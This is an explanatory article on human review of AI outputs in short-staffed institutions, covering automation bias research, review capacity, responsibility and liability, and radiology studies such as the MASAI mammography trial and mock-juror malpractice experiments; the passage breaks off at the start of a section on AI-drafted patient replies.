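# Human review of AI outputs in understaffed institutions, and who is responsible for the errors

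## What it means to review and approve an AI output

Human review of AI outputs means that a person checks what an AI system produces before it takes effect. Hospitals, councils, insurers, police forces and law offices use it for draft documents, risk scores and recommendations, often because they are short of staff and hope the AI will save time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that a human "in the loop" is fast becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, from the White House's policy framework to state legislation. Spatola worries that policymakers will confuse human presence with human judgment. Requiring human review doesn't settle whether the reviewer will catch the errors or who is responsible for the ones that get through.

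A council housing office, for example, might use software to read each applicant's file and draft a decision letter. Each draft waits in a queue until one of two caseworkers opens it and approves, edits or rejects it. No letter goes out without approval, and the system records which caseworker approved each letter and when.

In this office, the caseworker is the reviewer, the person who must check an AI output before it takes effect. The council is the institution, which uses the AI and employs the reviewer. A separate company, the developer, built the software. The stored approval is the sign-off, the recorded act by which a reviewer approves an output and becomes answerable for it. The caseworkers' override rate is the share of drafts they change or reject.

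Human oversight is a wider term that covers all the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, reject or stop what it does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that oversight is deliberate, meaning that someone has to assign the job and train people for it. They consider it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, which a count of approvals doesn't measure. They also distinguish oversight of single outputs, which the caseworkers do, from oversight of the system as a whole. A manager would be overseeing the system if they noticed that the software kept misreading one type of payslip and had the developer fix it.

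*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares two positions that a person can hold: a "gate", where nothing comes out until the person acts, and a "switch", where the process runs by itself and the person can interrupt it. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it becomes. Baum and Laux point out that someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without exercising judgment is in the loop but is not an overseer. A supervisor who falls behind at a switch lets unexamined letters go out, while a caseworker who falls behind at a gate keeps families waiting and can end the wait most quickly by approving their cases without review.

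### What a signature asserts

The caseworker's click could mean that they have read the letter, that they have checked its income figure, dates and cited rule against the file, or only that they will take the consequences if something is wrong. The council's records look the same in all three cases, even though reading a one-page letter takes a minute, checking it against a thick file takes several, and accepting the consequences takes a second.

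In some industries, signers must state what their signature means. Under a US federal rule for electronic records, set out in eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, a signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". A label such as "review" still leaves open what the signer checked. In *Signatures*, a column for drug manufacturers, Schmitt (2019) replies to a company whose documents carried the names and titles of up to ten reviewers. An auditor had objected that nobody had defined what each of them was supposed to check. Schmitt recommends defining in writing what each signature covers. On a procedure for cleaning equipment, the operators confirm that a person can carry out the steps, the validation team compares them with earlier tests, and the quality unit looks at the template and the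 regulations. Schmitt ends by asking whether the company is still sure it needs ten reviewers.

Doctors have signed medical records while stating that they had not read them. *Dictated but not read* (CMPA, 2016), advice from the Canadian association that protects doctors in legal difficulty, describes transcribed reports that enter the medical record under that label. The doctor may authenticate them days later, or never. *Why Disclaimers Don't Belong in Patient Charts* (Ayers, 2026) finds the phrase still used in urgent care notes, where templates often insert it automatically to protect against liability.

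A disclaimer that a note may contain uncorrected voice-recognition errors appears to give the doctor who signs it little protection. Horty Springer, a firm of health lawyers, advises that such a disclaimer probably increases the doctor's risk of liability. Beaumont, a hospital group, told its doctors that they must confirm that a note is accurate before they sign it, and that a disclaimer gives them no legal protection. So a doctor may sign to mean "these are roughly my words" while the hospital takes the signature to mean "this note is correct". AI drafting widens this gap, because a doctor who dictates a note knows what they meant to say, while the reviewer of an AI draft starts from sentences they didn't compose.

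### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who reads every draft may not judge it independently. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output against other available evidence (an error of commission) or to miss what it fails to flag (an error of omission). A caseworker makes an error of commission by approving a draft letter that gives an income twice the figure on the payslip. If the file mentions a disabled child and the draft does not, the caseworker may make an error of omission because the letter is fluent and nothing in it looks out of place.

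Omissions are harder to notice and to study. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of US military cadets with the general public, reports automation bias at 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Those figures cover only commission errors, because respondents had no chance to correct anything the AI had not addressed.

Aviation researchers developed the idea in the 1990s. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulator through eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on the map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told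 them that the gauges were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

In *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, Skitka found that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not flag (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported these percentages to the industry. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (about 65%), even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. This last figure has no comparison group because the other students received no instructions from the aid.

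Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have kept the aid, perhaps rightly, but might never have noticed the new errors that came with it. The students followed the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

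In related simulator trials that Aviation Today describes, nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, then said on a questionnaire that such a warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka's explanations were that people avoid mental effort, work less hard when they share a task, feel less responsible for shared work, and defer to authority, which a computer can seem to have.

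With current tools, the effort needed to correct an error still affects whether people correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work or when they thought well of AI. An office can create that extra work unintentionally, for instance by letting reviewers approve an output with one click but requiring them to fill in a form to reject it.

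Complacency, which people often confuse with automation bias, means becoming less watchful. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, finds that it occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. A caseworker can be complacent without making an error if every draft happens to be correct, whereas automation bias appears in decisions, and only when the output is wrong or incomplete.

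Relying on a tool that is usually right is a different matter, and often sensible. If 95 drafts in 100 are sound, a caseworker who has found nothing wrong with a draft has good reason to expect that it is sound. One approved error does not show that the caseworker's judgment was poor. It is evidence of bias only if the caseworker passed over contrary evidence that was within reach. In the simulator that evidence was on a gauge a few centimetres away, whereas in the housing office it is in a file that may take eight minutes to go through. Alberdi and co-authors (2009) warned that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people err and so lead to remedies that do not work, commonly more training.

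A fair measure of reliance on AI also has to count the times it helped. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with advice, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake, while the other 38, about 7% of all the assessments, replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A better or worse AI would change that balance, so the 7% is a result for these experts using this tool, not a fixed rate for pathologists.

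### Review capacity

How much a reviewer can check depends as much on the time available as on psychology. Review capacity is the number of outputs that the available staff can check properly in a given time. Suppose that the two caseworkers have 720 minutes a day between them for reviewing and that a proper check takes 8 minutes, so their capacity is 90 letters a day. Suppose also that 5% of drafts contain a serious flaw and that a proper check catches 80% of flaws. These invented figures show what happens when the software begins to draft letters faster than the two caseworkers can check them.

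| | 60 drafts a day | 200 drafts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Checked properly | 60 | 90 |
| Approved without a check | 0 | 110 |
| Flawed drafts arriving | 3 | 10 |
| Flawed drafts caught | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Flawed letters going out | 0.6 | 6.4 |

The caseworkers have 720 minutes a day for review. Checking 60 drafts takes 480 minutes, but checking 200 would take 1,600. If they check 90 of the 200 properly and approve the other 110 without examining them, 0.9 flawed letters a day get past the checks and another 5.5 go out unchecked. The number of flawed letters sent rises more than tenfold when the number of drafts a little more than triples, even though neither the software nor the caseworkers have become less accurate.

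If the caseworkers reject only flawed drafts, the override rate falls from 4% at 60 drafts (2.4 out of 60) to 1.8% at 200 (3.6 out of 200). A manager could easily mistake that drop for an improvement in the AI.

The caseworkers could instead give every letter 3.6 minutes. This would be better if a 3.6-minute check finds more than 36% of flaws, because fewer than 6.4 flawed letters would then go out. It might find that many if most mistakes are visible on the page, but not if the caseworker needs the first three minutes to open the file and find the right document. The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* gives a partial hint about hurried checks. Time pressure left the frequency of automation bias at about 7% but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Only descriptive statistics support that, because there were so few cases, and the experts were judging images and had no long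 files to read.

People who are short of time do not necessarily adapt at once. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most set out to regrade everything by hand and found that they could not. "You still had to read everything," one complained. On reflection, all four workshop groups preferred to check a selection, such as answers with no points or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse.

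Choosing which letters to check can help a lot if the reviewer knows which ones are likely to be flawed. If the caseworkers had picked 90 letters that included eight of the day's ten flawed ones, they would have caught 6.4 and sent out the other 3.6. But the workshop did not measure whether participants' hunches about risky cases were right, and a wrong hunch only changes which errors go unchecked. Signing off on all 200 letters also becomes hard to defend, because the caseworkers would be certifying 110 letters they had not checked. The caseworkers did not set the number of letters, and institutions let review time shrink for their own reasons, including budgets.

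### Kinds of responsibility

If one of those 6.4 letters wrongly refuses a family a home, people will ask who is responsible, but they may be asking about different things.

Causal responsibility concerns who or what contributed to the outcome. Here that includes the developer whose software misread the file, the manager who raised the daily volume, and the caseworker who clicked to approve the letter. Contributing to an error does not by itself put someone at fault. A duty of a role is what someone's position requires of them. The caseworker's job description may require checking every letter, and the manager's may require providing adequate staffing, so both can fail in a duty over the same letter.

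People are morally responsible for an act or its outcome when they can fairly be blamed or praised for it, which usually depends on what they knew and could control. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight, which Faas and colleagues adopt. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to intervene, self-control (which an exhausted reviewer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. These conditions are also close to what a reasonable person would want to know about before blaming the caseworker. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

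Accountability is the obligation to explain. The family can demand to know why the council refused them, and somebody has to answer, even if that person did nothing wrong. The stored name makes the caseworker easy to find, but it does little to help the family find whoever set the workload at 200 letters a day.

Legal liability means being bound by law to pay, or to accept a penalty, for a harm or breach. It can fall on someone whom nobody would blame. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in their work, so the council may have to pay for the caseworker's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong. The council can also be negligent itself. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* explains the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use to test for negligence. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is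 the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

The housing office's figures allow this calculation. Checking the other 110 letters would take 880 minutes a day, or about 2.4 more caseworkers at 360 minutes each, and would stop 4.4 flawed letters a day. Hiring them is worthwhile if the average flawed letter does more harm than about 56% of one caseworker's daily cost. A wrongful refusal of housing plainly does. Htin thinks the calculation is rarely this clear, because nobody can say how much effort a sufficient check of opaque AI would take, and courts then tend to reason backwards from the accident. Still, the example shows that only the council, not the caseworker, can hire the extra staff. Whether overload excuses a caseworker who signs anyway is a separate question.

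The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines cases in which the human operator absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation stays intact.

One of these cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. The backup pipes could not help because a routine test two days earlier had left their valves closed, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed. The control room also had no direct reading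 of the water level in the steam generator. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they believed there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps.

Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish does not deny that the operators played a large part in causing the accident, but she objects to ending the explanation there. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. Designers had built a control room that did not show the operators what they most needed to know. News coverage nonetheless focused on the operators.

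Elish writes about public blame, not theories of legal liability, though she expects public perceptions to influence official reports and the law. She also gives an example of a failure that produced no crumple zone: the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its technicians had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong, the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The housing caseworker is more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because the file was available all along, and anyone who opens it after the family complains can see in a few minutes what a proper check would have found.

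## Radiologists who read scans with AI

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images and sign reports that other doctors act on. AI is more widely used in radiology than in most of medicine, and researchers have tested it more rigorously there, including in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiology is therefore a good field for studying whether AI can relieve short-staffed reviewers, and what those reviewers do when it is wrong.

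Britain does not have enough radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortage of consultants, the senior grade, at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and expects it to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. The college represents radiologists, and the percentage depends on its own estimate of how many doctors safe care requires. But head counts also suggest a shortage. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows* reports that Britain has 10.3 radiologists for every 100,000 people, compared with an average of 12.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

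Over the past five years, complex scans have increased by 5.9% a year and the workforce by 3.9%. In 2025, hospitals spent £362 million on overtime, temporary staff and outside companies to get scans read, enough to pay for 3,033 consultants. Yet 38% of radiology departments had a recruitment freeze that year, so the shortage is partly due to how hospitals budget.

AI can be used before, during or after a radiologist's reading of a scan. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) gives examples of each. Before the reading, software can sort the queue so that urgent scans come first. In one deployment, this cut the average wait for a report on patients with a blood clot in the lung from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. During the reading, software can mark suspicious spots or give a risk score. Afterwards, it can send a scan back for another look if the AI flagged something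 the radiologists did not.

A radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's marks can compare it with the AI's, while one who starts from the marks may search the rest of the image less carefully. In Britain, 75% of radiology departments now use AI. It helps interpret images in 58% of those departments, sorts the queue in 26% and drafts reports in 11%.

### The MASAI trial

Breast screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read every woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The second reading doubles the work but finds few cancers that the first one missed. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an estimate of 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. Their trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether AI could pick out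 the mammograms that needed a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also flagged the top 1% as "extra high risk". Radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

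Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists read the images without the marks before switching them on. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to bias radiologists in a useful way. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

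*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) adds the final results after two years of follow-up.

| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
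|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings, without having to review any faster. Almost all of the reduction came from dropping the second reader for most examinations. Only the 3,800 examinations (7.2%) that scored 10 had two readers.

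An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers chose the rate of these cancers as the main outcome because it reflects what screening failed to catch, including errors of omission that would otherwise go unnoticed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The trial is therefore good evidence that reading with AI left at most slightly more cancers undetected, but it does not establish whether AI reduced the number.

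Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, so screening found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening.

One group had 420 cancers and the other 355, which is slightly odd because random assignment should have made the numbers about equal. Chance may explain some of the gap. Some of the extra cancers were presumably ones that the other group's radiologists would find at a later round, and finding those earlier would be a real benefit. Others might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring on that last point, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and none of the increase was in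 the lowest-grade early type. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Even so, this trial makes the best case of any study that AI can relieve short-staffed reviewers. It ran inside an ordinary screening programme, and only 172 women declined to take part. It measured the radiologists' workload and, over two years of follow-up, what they had missed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, covers it alongside two other prospective studies, neither of which assigned women to groups at random. One, in Sweden, compared different ways of reading the same women's images. The other followed a Korean programme that already uses a single reader, so there was no second reading for AI to save.

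Larger programmes have reported similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark cut its reading workload by 33.5% with AI, while cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither country randomly assigned women to have their scans read with AI, so other differences between the groups could account for part of the results.

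MASAI has limits that matter to a hospital thinking of copying it. All the reading took place at one unit in Malmö, with one AI product and 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience. Only those with over two years' experience could read alone. The AI group had fewer diagnoses of invasive lobular cancer (31 against 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, though with numbers this small the difference may be due to chance. The researchers also did not measure how long radiologists spent reading. After the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues estimated that AI had saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour. If radiologists spent longer on each image because of the AI's scores and marks, the true saving was smaller.

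The radiologists also often disagreed with the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women it had flagged as extra high risk, its most urgent category, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues credit this willingness to discard flags with keeping false alarms down. If the radiologists had recalled the other 400 or so women, total recalls would have risen from 1,110 to about 1,510.

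The AI was more useful for identifying examinations that were unlikely to show cancer. Among the first 30,464 examinations with a score of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one per 5,000. Removing the second reader from those examinations saved a lot of time with little loss in cancer detection.

When only one radiologist reads a scan, no colleague can catch a missed cancer at screening or share responsibility for the reading. The researchers had worried that people reading alone would become anxious and send more cases to consensus meetings, where two radiologists decide together, but the rate was similar, at 3.8% with AI and 3.7% without it. Lång and colleagues also worried that, in the longer term, proof of the AI's safety might itself lead radiologists to rely on it too much.

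### When AI adds to the work

Most British radiologists have not had their workload cut by close to 44%. Among departments that use AI to interpret images, the Royal College of Radiologists found that 13% thought it had reduced their workload, 15% thought it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. One radiologist said of stroke scans, "I have to check the AI and I often conclude that it is incorrect." The radiologist must then explain the disagreement in the report, which takes more time.

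Azeem Alam, a radiologist training in London, gave a similar account at a conference covered by EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026). A tool that looks for nodules on lung scans may find one real nodule and nine false ones, and Alam's clinical director wants the radiologists to explain why each false one is false. If each explanation took a minute, a radiologist would spend nine minutes explaining false nodules for every real one. Alam said that radiologists end up ignoring the tools altogether. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and considers himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school, that AI adds work and forces him to make more decisions every day.

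These accounts are more consistent with MASAI than they seem. In Sweden, the AI's score replaced a human reading. In the British examples, the radiologist still does the whole reading and must also deal with the AI's findings. Such a tool may still be worth having if it finds disease earlier, but it can reduce the radiologist's workload only if it is accurate enough to speed up the reading or the hospital removes some other task. The order to explain every false nodule came from a manager and was not a requirement of the software.

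The census calls for some caution because it recorded clinical directors' impressions of the past 12 months, some of the tools had only just arrived, and nobody timed the work. MASAI offers firmer evidence because it counted readings, but it didn't measure how long they took either.

Even when well planned, replacing a radiologist with AI can add back some of the work it saves. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a Swedish trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. Independent human readings fell by half, but disputes that needed a further decision rose by 38%. In another evaluation, total human readings fell by 41% and disputes rose by 11%. Researchers in Germany have instead tried adding AI as an extra reader after two humans, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. This design may find more cancers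 but keeps both human readings.

### How often radiologists follow a wrong suggestion

MASAI measured what radiologists and AI missed together, but not how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong. Experimenters can test that by planting errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

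When the AI suggested the correct grade for a mammogram, inexperienced radiologists chose that grade about 80% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81% and very experienced ones 82%. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell to 20%, 25% and 46%. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, radiologists at every level of experience were equally likely to accept a suggested grade that was too low, an error that can send a patient with cancer home.

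These percentages don't predict error rates in hospitals, because the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases and few hospitals would buy a tool that was wrong so often. The drop in accuracy is also measured against cases where radiologists saw a correct suggestion, so it combines the loss of good advice with the harm done by bad advice. In addition, a wrong BI-RADS grade doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

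A trial with a more accurate AI shows how much the error rate matters. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). In 12 cases (0.2%), a pathologist gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, while in 477 cases a wrong answer became right. Suppose a reader's accuracy drops by 60 percentage points whenever the AI errs, as it did for Dratsch's least experienced group. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time would then lead to 18 fewer correct answers in every 100, compared with 1.4 fewer for an AI that is wrong 2.3% of the time.

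But the pathologists were not much better at resisting the AI's errors when they saw them. They gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93 of the 120 cases. In 81 of those they had also been wrong without it, and in the other 12 they had abandoned a right answer. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses could have been right beforehand, so the pathologists gave up at least three in ten of their right answers. The total harm was small mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. A low error rate might even make each error harder to catch, because someone who sees a bad suggestion in only one case in 40 has less reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one in almost every third case, and may stop checking.

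AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that some of the errors happened because the radiologists never gathered the evidence, rather than because they weighed it and then deferred to the AI.

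Results from other recent experiments differ on how much training protects people against AI errors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. Those in their fourth and fifth years scored 90.7% when it was sound and 89.3% when it was wrong. That looks far more encouraging than Dratsch's result for experts. However, the trainees read written descriptions of images that someone else had already examined, and the estimates were wrong in half the cases, often by a wide margin.

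How an AI presents its advice also affects how often radiologists repeat its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases, with or without advice from GPT-4, which is now an old model. When the AI's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases. Those who saw a single diagnosis or a step-by-step explanation did so in 25% to 31%. Step-by-step explanations also raised overall accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working without AI. The ranked list seems to have discouraged doubt, even though it resembles how doctors normally think through a diagnosis.

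Reviewers do not always trust a machine more than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists read scans second, after either an AI or a human. Their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one. Final accuracy was still lower with an AI first reader than with a human one (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

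A common proposal is to have radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's. Sánchez prefers this approach, in which the AI's answer becomes one more piece of evidence. It at least makes the AI's influence visible. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a grade because the AI pointed to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, which is a weak reason to feel more confident.

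Reading first does not always prevent the AI from misleading the reader. The tumour-cell experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also wrote down their own estimates first, but they still sometimes gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The best support for reading first comes from research on a different question, who gets the blame for errors.

### How mock jurors judged a missed bleed

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues ran two experiments in which members of the public judged a radiologist in an invented malpractice case. The first appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives its main results. More than 1,300 people read about two cases. In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in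 the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in what the AI had found and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes.

In all three versions of the brain case, the radiologist made the same mistake of missing a bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and almost three-quarters when the AI had found it.

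The two remaining versions gave the AI's error rate. In one, participants learned that the AI had missed the bleed and how often its all-clears are wrong. A third of them sided with the patient, compared with half of those who were not given the figure. In the other, the AI had found the bleed and participants learned how often its alarms are false, which also made them more lenient towards the radiologist. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic, so disagreeing with it looks careless until they hear that it makes mistakes. A radiologist in court would probably have to get these figures from the hospital or the developer.

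Nature Health published the second experiment in March 2026. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the paper, sets out the story. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and has a brain scan, which the AI correctly flags as abnormal. The radiologist sees no bleeding, and the patient receives a blood thinner and suffers permanent brain damage as a result.

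The 282 participants each read one of two versions of that story. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the second, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with the flag. Of the 142 people who read the first version, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read the second.

Jurors found against the radiologist who read twice less often, by almost 22 percentage points, even though that radiologist had missed the bleed both times. The share who did so is close to the 56% for a radiologist without any AI in the first experiment, although those were different participants. The jurors' view is defensible, because someone who looks again after a warning has taken more care than someone who looks once. The experiment doesn't show whether jurors were influenced by the number of readings or by the fact that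 one of them came before the AI's answer.

The participants were judging the radiologist by a workflow that radiologists often don't choose. A hospital buys the software, connects it to the queue and sets the pace of work. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the findings would help people decide whether to buy an AI product or direct doctors to follow a certain workflow. Two equally able radiologists at different hospitals could make the same mistake but have quite different chances of being found liable because their managers had set up the software differently.

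Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that the workflow that protects the radiologist also takes longer, and leaves each practice to weigh reading time against legal risk. Nobody has measured the extra time. Lång and colleagues assume a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If a second look added half a minute to each, the rate would fall to about 35 an hour. A department already a third short of staff would have to find the extra time. If it chooses the faster workflow, the hospital can read more scans, but the radiologist becomes easier to blame. A hospital that employs the radiologist may also have to pay the damages.

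Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher who worked on both studies, describes what radiologists may learn from the first experiment: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The safest course for them is then to agree with every alarm and order more tests, which cost money and frighten patients. The MASAI radiologists instead sent home about 400 women whom the AI had flagged as extra high risk. Unless radiologists are willing to overrule the AI in this way, screening ends up recalling large numbers of healthy women. But if one of the women sent home turned out to have cancer, the decision could look like the missed bleed in an American court, because the hospital's records would contain both the AI's warning and the name of the doctor who dismissed it.

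Real trials differ from these experiments in ways that could change the result. The participants read a short written story and answered a question about the radiologist's duty of care. They did not hear expert witnesses argue over whether the bleed was visible, or discuss the case with other jurors. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury because the two sides settle privately, which is partly why the researchers used an invented case. Lawyers may well use such results when deciding how much to offer. The second experiment also used only one story, in which the AI was right. It can't show that reading twice catches more bleeds, because the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions.

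The participants also judged only the radiologist, not the hospital that had decided how many times its radiologists would read a scan. If they could have blamed the hospital as well, some of those who sided against the radiologist for reading only once might have faulted the hospital instead. Alam made a similar complaint about real cases at the London panel. The speakers all agreed that liability rests with the radiologist, but Alam added that this approach often leaves out the workflow problems that led to the mistake.

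## Doctors who approve AI-drafted replies to patients

A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply to a patient has to check it against the patient's message, the medical record and whatever they know about the patient, whereas a radiologist checks the AI's finding against an image. Primary care doctors in the US increasingly review such drafts because they receive more messages than they have time to answer.

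Patients send messages through portals, which are websites connected to their medical records, to ask about symptoms and test results and to request refills. Nearly 90% of American health systems have a portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Doctors often answer these messages after hours, and researchers have linked the workload to burnout.

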